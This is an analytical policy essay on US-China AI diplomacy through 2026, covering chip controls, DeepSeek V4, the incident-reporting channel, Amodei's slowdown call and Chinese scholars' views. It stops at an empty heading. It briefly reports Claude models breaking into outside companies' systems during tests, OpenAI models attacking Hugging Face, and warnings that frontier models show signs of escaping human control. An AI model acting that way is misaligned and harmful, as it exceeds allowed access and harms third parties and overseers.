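China had also been asking for international cooperation on AI since soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. It wanted a United Nations body, and its diplomats had even suggested pausing AI development. These requests are weaker evidence against Bessent than they look, because talks at the UN, where China has many friends, are different from direct talks with American technical experts. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* reports that China had so far resisted detailed discussions with the United States. Ryan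 Fedasiuk, a former Biden administration official, thinks China's stated worries about AI safety are a performance meant to make the Americans look bad.

The best evidence for Bessent's view comes from the Geneva talks. People familiar with them told The Economist that the Chinese delegates refused to discuss AI safety until Washington lifted its chip controls. In May 2026 Beijing agreed to a dialogue with most of the controls still in place, so it may have dropped that condition after seeing Mythos. But Xi had also agreed to the Geneva talks in 2023 while the controls were in force, and his delegates raised the condition only once the talks began. Only the new talks could therefore show whether China's position had softened. Washington had also just made a concession by clearing about ten Chinese companies to buy the H200.

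Washington's position had changed more than Beijing's. The Trump administration had dropped Biden's AI rules and attacked foreign governments and international bodies that wanted to coordinate their own, according to Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0*. By May 2026 it was considering whether to make companies submit new models for government vetting. Some American hawks were also reconsidering. Jeremie Harris, an AI policy analyst known for his hard line on China, said on his podcast in July that a treaty might have to be "on the table". He reasoned that the United States could not risk holding back its own models for safety checks if China used the delay to get ahead.

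The order of events best fits the explanation that Beijing was already willing to talk and Washington became willing after Mythos. The model probably also gave the two governments something specific to discuss, since both have banks that hackers could attack. It may also have made Beijing more eager to talk, but nobody can separate that effect from the American change of mind, because both would have followed the same announcement.

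Beijing still seemed interested in talks after Kimi K3 appeared to close much of the gap with America in July. The Next Web reported that Chinese officials in August were looking for a "win-win" tone at the coming talks. This is some evidence that America's large lead was not the reason for Beijing's interest. But Xi was due to visit the United States on 24 September, so Beijing had a reason to keep relations friendly whatever it thought about the gap.

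We can learn little about Beijing's resistance from an agreement to talk, which is the smallest concession it could make, though even that carries some risk. Jeannette Chu, who used to handle export controls at the American embassy in Beijing, wants the dialogue because it would show Washington where China is succeeding and failing in AI, and how to exploit its weaknesses. Some in China fear this and suspect that American requests for safety data are a ruse to obtain technical secrets. The nuclear scholar Tong Zhao told The Economist that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. Beijing's acceptance of a dialogue days later doesn't refute him, because it had so far agreed only to meet.

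### What Beall heard in Beijing

Mark Beall supports Bessent's reading with a first-hand account in Townhall. He writes that every Chinese counterpart he met in the weeks before the summit could recite American policy, down to the sponsors of individual bills. They complained about American restrictions in the same order each time, ending with blacklists, and then asked to discuss "managed risk". He concludes that Trump's approach was working.

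Beall had reasons to hear it that way. He published the article, an appeal to Trump, on the day the summit opened, and wrote that Trump had the leverage and was the person most able to get a deal. The "competition floor" he campaigns for also depends on both the pressure and the Chinese wish to cooperate. He had held much the same view before the trip. RealClearWire's *The AI Deal of the Century* (2025) reports that he told Congress that year that there were two AI races, one for ordinary applications and one for superintelligence. None of this means he misreported the meetings, and he says he went to China sceptical of broad cooperation.

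A second set of conversations allows a partial check. Alvin Wang Graylin, a technology specialist at the Asia Society, attended the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July and ranked what his Chinese contacts wanted from Washington. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) lists removing companies from American blacklists as the most frequent request, which his contacts considered an easy way to show good faith. They also wanted access to the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC. This confirms that American restrictions were a prominent concern, although Beall heard about the blacklists last.

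Graylin's account is less encouraging about safety. Several of his contacts, unprompted, supported an international standard for testing AI, modelled on the UN's nuclear inspectorate. But he found that the leading Chinese laboratories mostly treat safety as a matter of complying with government rules. He also thinks regulators are unlikely to give much support to proposals about AI escaping human control, one of the two risks on which Beall wants to cooperate. Hacking and biological weapons seemed to him more promising subjects. His colleague Paul Triolo was more impressed, and thought Chinese safety researchers had made a great deal of progress since 2025.

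Several of Graylin's contacts also drew the opposite lesson about pressure, arguing that chip restrictions make Chinese AI less safe because laboratories short of computing power skimp on testing. They have an obvious interest in saying so, just as Beall has in his conclusion. People might make the same complaints because pressure has made them ready to bargain or simply because they want it to stop, and neither traveller reports a Chinese offer that would show which is the case.

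### DeepSeek V4

DeepSeek released V4 on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic declared its model too dangerous to release publicly. Anyone could download V4 and use it for almost any purpose. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* points out that this went against a recent trend of Chinese laboratories keeping their best models closed.

DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), has chapters on the model's design, computing infrastructure, training and test scores, but none on safety. American laboratories usually publish the results of tests for dangerous abilities and describe the safeguards they have added. The Economist's article suggests that Chinese laboratories may do less because their models are not yet powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, or because they lack the time and money. The missing chapter doesn't prove that DeepSeek ran no tests, and Chinese law requires some before a public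 service can open. But evidently, even after Mythos, DeepSeek saw no need to reassure anyone about safety and Beijing didn't require it to.

DeepSeek's admission that V4 trails the best models may help explain this. A laboratory that thinks competitors already sell better models can tell itself that publishing its own adds little danger. That excuse gets weaker as the gap closes, and a laboratory in the lead can't use it.

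### Reports that Beijing would close its best models

On 7 July, Reuters reported that China's Commerce Ministry had spent a month meeting Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about restricting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. The officials discussed limits on both closed and open models, according to The Straits Times' version of the report, *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026). The limits might apply only to future models, and Reuters' sources did not know when or whether they would take effect.

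Limits on release would be a major concession. Graylin found that foreign customers had become the main source of growth for Chinese laboratories. Semafor's *China mulls curbing foreign access to its AI models* notes that restrictions could also undermine Beijing's offer of cheap AI to poorer countries. If Beijing was prepared to accept these consequences without any request from Washington, its reasons matter a good deal.

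Observers disagreed about why Beijing was considering limits on access to China's advanced models. The hawkish Washington think tank FDD's *Beijing Grapples With Controlling Its Domestic AI Sector* (2026) points to growing concern about the hacking abilities of China's own models. On this reading, Mythos showed Beijing what Chinese companies would soon be giving away. Trivium China's *Beijing considers limiting access to advanced models* (2026) argues that Beijing simply wanted the same control over its companies' models that Washington had just exercised over Anthropic's. A third possibility is that China was guarding valuable technology. A Financial Times headline listed by the Hoover Institution (2026) described consultations on how to stop the West acquiring Chinese technology and start-ups.

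The main reason was the wish to guard technology. At the same meetings, officials discussed making the theft of AI technology a national security offence and restricting who could invest in start-ups, neither of which would stop a criminal from misusing a published model. In April the state planning agency had ordered the American company Meta to undo its $2 billion purchase of Manus, a start-up with Chinese founders. Safety was probably a reason too. In May, Chinese legal experts had proposed sorting open models by risk, in a discussion summarised by a journal of the Supreme People's Court. Under the proposal, developers of basic tools would only have to file a notice, more advanced tools would face a security review, and the most sensitive models would stay unpublished or inside China.

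The releases continued in July, when Moonshot published Kimi K3 under a licence that allows free downloading. The next day, Xi told the Shanghai conference that countries should encourage open source. He also called for AI to be secure and controllable, and for better measures against losing control of it. MacCarthy (2026) wrote in *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed, but laboratory leaders told Graylin that the government had put no such pressure on them. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Beijing had not decided.

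The rules Beijing proposed in October were milder than the July reports had suggested. They would put export controls on 23 AI technologies, including large language models, but foreigners could still use Chinese models through websites and apps. Developers must register to release models openly and license them abroad, which gives Beijing a way to stop a release. On 22 October an account linked to state television said that DeepSeek and MiniMax, the first known applicants, had completed this registration, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global, but it wants control* (2026).

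### Does capability bring its own reasons for restraint?

The October distinction makes sense for safety, because a company that runs a model on its own servers can cut off a user who is planning an attack, but nobody can recall a downloaded model. It makes equal sense for a government that wants to keep its technology at home. If the authorities test a model's hacking ability before registering it, that would suggest the motive is safety, while asking only who receives the technology would suggest industrial policy.

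Webster describes a reason for restraint that should grow stronger as China closes the gap with the United States. Several Chinese experts told him that if advanced AI produces an unexpected danger, the Americans will probably encounter it first. A country about six months behind can watch what goes wrong, then block or modify its own models before they reach the same point, which makes caution less urgent for Beijing. If China caught up, it would lose this early warning, and its own companies might cause the first accident. Webster thinks a disaster traced to a Chinese model could bring recriminations like those over Covid.

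He also gives reasons why Mythos-level skill alone might not change Beijing's mind. Chinese networks were already vulnerable to American spies, so a new tool changes the form of the threat more than its size. Anthropic used an expert team and a great deal of computing power to find the thousands of flaws, and most criminals lack those resources. Beijing could also respond without a ban, for example by making developers remove dangerous material from training data.

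Mythos and its aftermath are some evidence that *R*, the value to Beijing of removing a risk, rises with Chinese capability. Officials started discussing limits on the release of the most advanced Chinese models when those models were getting close to the frontier. But an American model and American export controls had prompted much of that discussion, so Chinese progress was at most one cause. The limits also concerned who could obtain Chinese models. The reports give no sign that officials considered building them more slowly, and Zhou's call for a Chinese Mythos implies building them faster.

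Beijing would also be acting alone, so nobody at home could call a limit on release a surrender. It would find the same limit harder to accept as an American demand. Washington might therefore get tighter limits on Chinese open models if it kept the subject off the agenda, although it would then have no promise to hold Beijing to.

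## The slowdown proposal and the agreements of autumn 2026

In July 2026 Beijing was considering, for its own reasons, limits on the release of its best models. In September Dario Amodei, the head of the American company Anthropic, went much further and called for slower development of frontier models. China's Foreign Ministry responded with a rebuke on 14 September. Twelve days later Beijing announced that it had agreed with Washington to hold a dialogue on AI and set up an incident channel.

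The capability gap can't explain why Beijing's two answers differed, because it hardly changes in twelve days. Chinese perceptions of the gap don't seem to have changed much either. On 23 September, the day Xi arrived in Washington, the Chang'an Avenue Reading Club published an essay in which Zhou Li wrote that the gap at the frontier kept narrowing. He pointed out that Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had outscored Anthropic's Mythos 5 on one test of reasoning about software flaws. State media had been publishing similar claims since the spring.

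### What Amodei proposed and how Beijing replied

Amodei wanted the leading companies to slow down, but he said any slowdown by democratic countries should preserve American companies' advantage over China, according to a Reuters report cited by the Global Times reporter Chen Qingrui (2026) in *US AI race mind-set, fearmongering over China risk fragmenting global governance*. Lim says Amodei's essay presents AI development as a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes.

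Amodei's plan would annoy Beijing because it made everyone's safety depend on China's weakness. The further behind China is, the longer American companies can slow down to be careful. Suppose that American and Chinese models both improve by 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index and that China is 7 points, or about six months, behind. If American laboratories halved their pace and Chinese ones didn't, the slowdown would have to end within a year, before China drew level. If export controls had first stretched the lead to two years, or 28 points, the Americans could work at half speed for almost four years.

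On 14 September the Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper sound global governance of AI, and that all parties should promote open and inclusive development. Guo did not refuse to slow down in the remarks that Chen Qingrui reports, and no government had asked China to do so. Amodei runs a private company and could not offer Beijing anything on Washington's behalf. The exchange was more like an argument in the press than a negotiation, so it is weaker evidence of Chinese resistance than a rejected American proposal would be.

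Chinese commentators were more direct. Xin Qiang, an America specialist at Fudan University, told Chen Qingrui that no country should use AI governance to "lock in existing technological advantages" or to hold others back. This is close to the leverage argument, in which a country that is catching up refuses limits because they would fix it in second place. Ma Jihua, a technology industry analyst, said that China's progress "will not be constrained by the US". That sounds more like the expectations argument, though neither man mentioned what the Chinese public wanted.

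The same article also criticised American politicians for neglecting safety. It reported that President Trump had dismissed critics of AI as "very negative forces" and that House Speaker Mike Johnson did not want Congress to lead on AI safety rules. It then listed recent American accidents and warnings, including four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had broken into outside companies' systems during tests. Xin thought Washington was neglecting safety because it feared China. Chinese state media could therefore accuse Amodei of using safety to contain China and Trump of ignoring safety to beat it. Both are complaints about an American policy premised on staying ahead of China.

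Beijing let its own public read about the danger. On 10 September the state news site Guangming Online ran a Global Times story in which three Anthropic researchers warned that AI could destroy humanity within the decade. Cowhig (2026) translated it in *US, PRC Press on AI Doomsday Warnings*. If the government had considered such warnings harmful in themselves, its own newspapers would probably not have printed them. Guo's objection to "fear-mongering" makes more sense as an objection to how Amodei used the fear.

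### The New York session and the September agreements

Six days after Guo's rebuke, Vice Premier He Lifeng met Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trade Representative Jamieson Greer in New York. They spent the day on trade, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) has one sentence on AI, at the end. But *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry confirmed on 24 September that the meeting was the two countries' first AI dialogue. The ministry was presumably counting from the May summit, since the two governments had held AI talks in Geneva in 2024.

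In New York, Bessent proposed that each government notify the other of AI incidents that affect national security. Xi and Trump agreed to this by the end of Xi's state visit on 25 September. Beijing accepted the American request much faster than it settled the 2024 agreement on nuclear weapons, a single sentence that took the two governments more than a year. It may have been considering the idea before Bessent proposed it, as officials had known since May that a dialogue was coming.

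The White House published its account late on 25 September and Beijing followed the next day. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reports that the two countries would exchange views on the risks and benefits of AI, hold the next round in November and establish a communication channel for AI-related incidents. Berkowitz reported that the American version adds that both sides agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, but Xinhua's announcement calls it artificial intelligence.

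The two governments left the hard parts of the incident channel undefined. Berkowitz noted that it wasn't clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other. Each government can therefore decide for itself what to report. By 17 November they had still not said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

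At the summit, the two sides also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, saw an effort to make stability between the countries last by relying on working-level officials as well as the two presidents. If he is right, the AI channel was part of a general repair of relations, and Beijing might have agreed to it that week whatever it thought about AI. On 28 September, two weeks after Guo's rebuke, China called dialogue with the United States an "important pathway", according to The Express Tribune's *China says dialogue with US ‘important pathway’ for advancing AI* (2026).

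### Why the answers differed

The simplest explanation is that China had far more to lose from a slowdown, which would delay the models Beijing is relying on for growth and influence. An incident channel would not delay them, and may even favour the country that is behind. The best-known accidents of 2026 involved American models. In one, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. China could therefore expect to receive more warnings than it sent, at least at first.

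Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the kind of risk that Americans were debating. He suggested that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" (Thorbecke, 2026, *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*). If only the most capable models cause serious incidents, a trailing country learns a lot from a channel for reporting incidents and discloses little. That advantage would shrink as Chinese models improved and had accidents too. An honest report of a Chinese accident would also give Washington information about unreleased Chinese models. Progress could therefore make Beijing less willing to use the channel that it readily accepted in September.

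Amodei's framing may also have mattered, since Beijing was unlikely to welcome a plan that divided countries into democracies and autocracies and counted China among the autocracies. At the White House on 24 September, Xi spoke of China and the United States as partners with "both the capability and responsibility" to develop and manage AI for good. But part of what looks like a problem of framing lay in the plan's terms. Even without any reference to democracy, the plan would have slowed American companies only for as long as China stayed behind.

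Amodei was an especially unwelcome messenger because his company had kept Mythos from Chinese users and supported the chip restrictions. Liu Shengyu, a researcher at DeepSeek, wrote on 13 September that he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply advanced AI openly and cheaply, and especially didn't want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. Zhang (2026) translates the post in *How Chinese AI Radicalizes*. Liu also expected AI to overtake him soon at his speciality, writing the low-level code that makes models run fast. He kept working because he thought other companies would build such systems anyway. His fear that one American company might own the technology seems to have strengthened his case for racing.

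On 23 September Amodei asked the UN Security Council for something much easier. He suggested starting with agreements that every country could accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons, then adding ways to verify them and a global alert system. Xi and Trump agreed on a two-country alert system within two days. Bessent had already made the American proposal by then, so the agreement doesn't show that Beijing had warmed to Amodei. It does show that Beijing would accept an idea he also supported, provided that it required only a small concession and came from a government.

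The last difference was that Trump opposed a slowdown, which kept the issue from being negotiated at all. On 13 September he said that whoever wins the AI race "wins". At the UN General Assembly on 22 September he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI. Two days later he wrote that he wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also." Xi did not repeat this at the White House. He talked about keeping AI under human control, in words that Roytburg found almost identical to those of speakers at the Security Council the day before.

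Trump's refusal on behalf of both countries suited Beijing very well, because it let Xi sound more responsible than Trump without having to accept or refuse a limit himself. Trump may have been reporting something Chinese officials had told him privately, or he may have assumed that they agreed with him. Either way, Washington never made an official slowdown proposal for China to answer.

All four differences favored Bessent's proposal over Amodei's, so September alone can't show which of them mattered most. By Trump's account, when he asked China to stop building nuclear weapons, it responded by demanding large American cuts. A friendlier request from a president did not make a burdensome limit acceptable. Yet Beijing accepted Bessent's incident channel despite his boasts in May about America's lead and American values. The burden on China therefore seems the best explanation for the two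 answers, while Amodei's reputation and language probably explain why the first was so sharp.

The events of September did not test the confidence argument. Its supporters expect a near-equal China to accept limits on equal terms, but Amodei proposed unequal ones. They can reasonably say that a joint slowdown plan, in which both countries stopped at the same level and Washington loosened its chip controls, might have got a different reply. Xin's objection to locking in advantages gives some reason to doubt this, because a joint stop would preserve whatever lead existed on the day it began, even if the proposal contained no insulting language.

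### Control and speed

The Chinese government's statements to its own people give some idea of which dangers it would make concessions to avoid. On 13 September Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, published an essay on AI. He put threats to social stability first, such as deepfakes, influence operations and "cognitive warfare", according to Thorbecke (2026) in *AI Armageddon Looks Different From China*. He put cyberattacks that steal personal and sensitive data second, and did not mention human extinction.

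His second fear had a recent example. That month Calif, a California company, had published a simulated attack on WeChat, the app that Chinese people use for much of daily life. The researchers had built the attack with AI tools, and Tencent, which owns WeChat, had dealt with the weakness. Chen's job also shapes his list, since a security minister can be expected to worry about subversion and spying.

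A slowdown at the frontier would do little about either of Chen's main fears, because existing models can produce deepfakes and help hackers. So *R*, the worked example's term for the value to Beijing of the risk a limit removes, would be small for Amodei's slowdown even if Chen took AI very seriously. An incident channel might help him more, by warning him that a foreign model had started attacking Chinese networks.

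Channing Lee of the Special Competitive Studies Project, an American think tank, argued in September that the Chinese debate weighs speed against control rather than against safety. If Lee is right, Americans who ask Beijing to trade some speed for safety are proposing a trade-off that Chinese officials don't think they face. On this view, Beijing will slow its companies where that gives the Party more power over what AI does in China. The registration rules proposed in October fit this view, because they would let the authorities stop a release without committing them to stop any. A pause agreed with Washington would also slow Chinese companies, but it would give foreigners some of the control.

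The state planning agency's statement of 3 November also fits Singer and Sheehan's theory. It announced that China would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system, as the news site ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*. Beijing had put off a comprehensive AI law in the years when it felt behind, so the theory predicts renewed interest in legislation from a more confident government. But Beijing could write, delay or relax these standards by itself, so they are weak evidence of its attitude to standards it would share with a rival.

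Lee's distinction becomes less clear once officials talk about "human control". The term can mean control over the people who use AI, which is mainly what Chen's essay was about, or human control over the AI itself, which is Amodei's concern. Xi's public phrase, that AI must always remain under human control, covers both. The first kind of control is compatible with racing ahead as long as the Party supervises the race, but the second might eventually require someone to stop racing.

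### The Qiushi essay

On 16 November, Qiushi, the Communist Party's theory journal, published an unusually authoritative Chinese warning about the second kind of control. *How to Respond to the Real Challenges of Global AI Governance* (2026), written under the name Qing Yuan, states that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. It warns that during an "intelligence explosion", AI could develop goals that differ from what humans expect, and might even threaten human survival. It adds that no country can manage such risks alone.

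According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. Beijing had already accepted that AI could cause catastrophic harm when it signed the Bletchley Declaration in 2023. But foreign hosts had drafted that text for many countries to sign, while Qiushi's main readers are Party officials. The language also contrasts sharply with Chen Yixin's essay, published only two months earlier.

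Whether the essay marks a change of policy is disputed. Jacquesthibs points out that some readers may take it as the journal's own view and that it doesn't call for slowing down. The meaning of its key term, *zhineng baofa*, is also uncertain. Some Chinese readers understand it as a looser "intelligence burst", without the American idea of AI that rapidly improves itself. Chinese companies were discussing self-improvement as a goal, however. Z.ai wanted its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called self-improvement "a very plain idea".

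On 27 November Qiushi's website republished the warning word for word in the first of three short articles drawn from the essay. An editor who thought the sentence went too far could easily have removed it then, so the warning was at least not a slip.

The rest of the essay is more familiar. The sentence about survival ends a long paragraph on deepfakes, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. Qing Yuan then blames unnamed countries for repeated export controls and exclusive clubs that bypass the United Nations, and argues that these have destroyed the trust needed for cooperation on military AI, open-source sharing and joint risk assessment. The complaint was not a reply to Washington's November chip curbs, because Washington announced them after the essay went online at nine in the morning Beijing time.

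Qing Yuan's proposed remedies are modest, and it is hard to see how any version of them would require DeepSeek to delay a model. Qing Yuan wants countries to draw safety red lines while leaving industry room to experiment and letting each government choose its own rules. International cooperation would start with less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings, public health and disaster relief, and build trust through projects that show results. Comparing tests of dangerous models would come later in this sequence, and a pause on training would come near the end.

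One passage does give Chinese officials a reason to support the incident channel. Qing Yuan complains that countries have incompatible rules for reporting security flaws, and that several flaws in widely used open models hurt companies in dozens of countries in 2026 because warnings came too late. A channel for sharing warnings would directly address that complaint. Beijing had agreed to the channel seven weeks earlier, so the essay may have been explaining that decision as much as signaling a new one.

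The essay suggests that Party theorists now accept loss of control as a legitimate subject. That could raise *R* over time, because officials can more easily defend a burdensome limit if the Party's own journal has described the danger. But the essay is poor evidence that Chinese progress caused the change. American companies disclosed a series of alarming incidents in August and September, and Chinese state media reported them. Those incidents may have worried Beijing more than China's progress in catching up with the United States did.

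### Shenzhen, 19 November

Before travelling to China for the Asia-Pacific summit, Bessent told an audience in New York that the two countries should "harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI. He said the Shenzhen meeting would advance the new dialogue, which was meant partly to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems". He expected the dialogue to cover ways of keeping "human judgment firmly in command of this technology", according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition*.

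In Shenzhen the two presidents again differed in public. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi called for AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *US President Trump rejects global AI regulation* (2026). The next day, however, Trump said that he and Xi "agree that we're going to do some joint guardrails", as jacquesthibs reports. In September he had been reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. He gave no details to show whether he had changed his mind or was only referring to the dialogue and the incident channel.

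Bessent described a more specific agreement. According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he told CNBC on 20 November that the presidents had agreed that humans should always be involved in any military decisions that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". This would go well beyond Biden and Xi's statement in Lima, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But Bessent's two phrases differ in scope, since a rule for "any" military decision would cover a drone choosing a target, while a rule for "major" actions might cover little more than starting a war.

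The Chinese record does not confirm the guardrails or the military agreement. It contains one sentence from Xi on the subject, saying that the two countries should strengthen communication and coordination to guard against AI's security risks and keep it under human control. *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026) reproduces the record, in which the sentence comes between mentions of fraud investigations and Taiwan. In the same record, Trump asks for more cooperation on "farm products, energy and super intelligence".

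American officials had also described more than their Chinese counterparts after the two earlier summits of 2026.

| Summit | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A protocol to keep powerful models from non-state actors | A dialogue between the governments |
| Washington, September | A "super intelligence" dialogue and incident channel, with a shared name for the technology | An AI dialogue and incident channel |
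| Shenzhen, November | Joint guardrails, and humans in military decisions | More communication on AI risks, and human control |

If the expectations argument is right, a government afraid of its public might accept limits quietly and leave them out of its own announcements. China's silence about Shenzhen fits that pattern, but it could have a simpler explanation, that Trump and Bessent exaggerated. Chinese diplomats would also have had good reason to advertise a definite rule on human control over weapons, because Xi had endorsed such control for nuclear weapons in 2024 and Qiushi had just called for a long-term dialogue on restraining autonomous weapons. More likely, Trump and Xi agreed on the principle in conversation, and Bessent described that as an agreement.

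Even by Bessent's account, neither side gave up much. He insisted that the military understanding had "nothing to do with competition", and said in the same interview that American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. Beijing could accept a human in the chain of command without slowing any laboratory's work. The two governments have announced no inspections that would show whether either military complied.

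Both governments had promised another session of the AI dialogue in November. They have announced no separate meeting of officials since Shenzhen, though they may count the summit itself as that session. The next likely occasion is the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time in 2026. An agreed list of incidents that each side must report would be a larger concession than any Beijing has made on AI so far, because Beijing could no longer decide case by case what to reveal.

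## What Chinese experts and the Chinese public say

Neither government has explained why Beijing accepted an incident channel in September 2026, or what it would want in return for a harder concession. Chinese scholars write about such questions more freely than officials do, and their work gives some idea of how Beijing might see its position. Polls of Chinese people about AI, America and their own country's strength help to test whether the public cares about winning as much as the expectations argument assumes.

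### Scholars who want equality first

Of the experts, Tong Zhao comes closest to endorsing the confidence argument, saying that Chinese strategists distrust agreements with a technologically superior counterpart. *AI creates a fearsome cold-war-style dilemma* links this distrust to the unequal treaties of the 19th century, which it says have made officials wary of deals that could slow China's development or lock it into second-tier status.

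This supports only half of the argument. Someone who distrusts a stronger partner may not trust an equal one either, and an official who fears being locked into second place has as much to fear when China is close behind as when it is far behind. Zhao also works at an American think tank and is describing what other people think.

Cai Cuihong, who studies AI governance at Fudan University, sets a condition for cooperation that doesn't depend on China catching up. In *Shared safety responsibility* (2026), which China Daily published on the day the May summit opened, she accepts that the United States still has an advantage in several fields and says China's strength is applying AI cheaply. She still wants the two countries to exchange incident reports, methods of testing models and ways of detecting deepfakes. But in a passage quoted in AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese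 experts are cautiously optimistic*, she says China won't accept "being folded passively" into frameworks that Washington defines alone. Washington could meet her condition by drafting the rules jointly with China.

Dong Ting of Tsinghua University thinks the argument over equality begins earlier, when countries decide what counts as a risk. In *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (2025), she argues that the American emphasis on existential risk from frontier models makes American companies both the source of the danger and indispensable partners in controlling it. A country without such models has little say in discussions of that risk. She doesn't discuss what would happen if China caught up, but her reasoning suggests the American definition would become less objectionable, because Chinese companies would be indispensable too.

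Military AI looks less promising. In a chapter of *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026), a collection by Xiao, Sun and colleagues from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), Qi Haotian writes that neither country is willing, or likely, to appear weak in the military use of AI, and that neither will make concessions there on its own initiative. He thinks both want to shift the balance in their favour, which makes their rivalry worse than an arms race between two countries that fear each other and only want to defend themselves. That gives each side a reason to refuse limits, however large or small the gap between them. But Qi expects fear of losing control of such systems to push the two countries towards managing the risks together.

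### Scholars who start from shared danger

Xue Lan, who advises the Chinese government, and Zeng Yi, who runs an AI safety institute in Beijing, ask for much more than Cai does. In late April 2026 they spoke by video to a panel on Capitol Hill hosted by Senator Bernie Sanders. "If one country is not safe, all of us are not safe," Xue said. Both men called for global efforts to regulate AI and even to slow its development. A slowdown is one of the more demanding safety concessions, and neither man is reported to have said that China must catch up first.

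Zeng had made a similar case that February in an interview with a commentator from People's Daily, the Communist Party's newspaper. In excerpts that China Daily published as *Superintelligence development* (2026), he says it is better to "slow down a bit" and make safety solid than to risk an irreversible disaster. He thinks today's methods of training models to follow human preferences will probably fail on a superintelligence, an AI that surpasses people in every respect.

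Zeng also says that countries with advanced AI have a greater duty to prevent reckless development. This resembles Beijing's demand that the largest nuclear arsenals shrink first. The principle is easy for a Chinese scientist to defend while America leads, but China would share the greater duty if it caught up. Zeng is probably sincere, since he has worked on AI safety for years, but officials who like the principle now may not like it once that duty also falls on China.

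Most of the scholars closest to the official dialogue are more cautious. Xiao Qian, the deputy director of CISS, called a sweeping framework "unrealistic" two days before the May summit and proposed narrow projects, including channels for reporting AI incidents. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, she suggests that each government start by designating an emergency contact. Her reason, which is unrelated to the capability gap, is that companies and universities in both countries hold most of the knowledge about frontier risks, while the governments, which have the power to handle a national crisis, are still learning about those risks.

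Her colleague Sun Chenghao hopes China and America will come to see themselves as "co-risk bearers" as well as competitors. He would first extend the 2024 statement on human control of nuclear weapons to Britain, France and Russia, then work out in detail which uses of AI around nuclear weapons are acceptable. A complete ban on AI in nuclear command systems seems unrealistic to him. On 24 September 2026, the day Xi met Trump at the White House, Sun said in China Daily's *Experts see scope for China-US cooperation on AI risks* (2026) that the two governments should name responsible departments and specify which incidents require notification. Zhou Bo, also at CISS, wanted clear conditions for using a crisis channel.

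The two presidents announced the channel shortly afterwards, but without the definitions. These scholars were a good guide to which concession Beijing would make, but too hopeful about how precise it would be. Their success was modest because the Americans were proposing the same thing. CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security since October 2019, so the similarity between Chinese and American proposals may come more from those meetings than from decisions by officials in Beijing.

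CICIR is a think tank that has long had ties to China's Ministry of State Security. Its essay of 13 May, summarised in AI Safety in China, cites Mythos and warns that losing control of AI could cause nuclear, biological, financial and social crises. It argues that only China and the United States have the resources to lead an effective response. That argument requires China to be one of the two leading powers, but not to have caught up with the United States.

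### Scholars who want China to speed up

Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen who advises Beijing, welcomed the Geneva talks of May 2024 but hoped they would not become a new "nuclear weapons negotiation". In an interview translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs, he calls the Soviet-American talks a cautious "cold peace" between countries that could destroy each other. He says nuclear weapons mostly sit unused while people deal with AI every day, so treating AI purely as a strategic weapon would be a disaster for both China and the United States. He also doubts that either country could keep the other's AI out.

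Zheng compared technology to a car that needs an engine and brakes. He thought America had the engine and China had the brakes, so each could learn from the other. He saw stimulating the engine as China's next step and thought the country had a significant chance of surpassing the United States. This is close to what we would expect from a trailing country under the leverage argument, since Zheng wanted both dialogue and faster development. But he was discussing domestic regulation, and nobody had asked him about a joint limit.

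In February 2025, a month after DeepSeek released R1, he acknowledged a wave of strong nationalist sentiment but warned that too much of it would be harmful. According to The Korea Times (2025), he said China still lagged far behind in technology and data quality. An adviser who tells Beijing this is trying to lower the expectations that are supposed to make compromise harder. His warning also implies that he thought those expectations had risen.

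The political economist Di Dongsheng is more combative. Di's *China's AI Strategy*, whose title borrows Mao's phrase about encircling the cities from the countryside, urges Beijing to use subsidies, finance and diplomatic pressure to get as many countries as possible to adopt Chinese AI. Someone with this plan would dislike limits on releasing models, because customers would go to the Americans instead. He might object less to a cap on the largest training runs, since cheap models that work well enough could win most of those customers.

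### Does anyone say that near-parity changes Beijing's answer?

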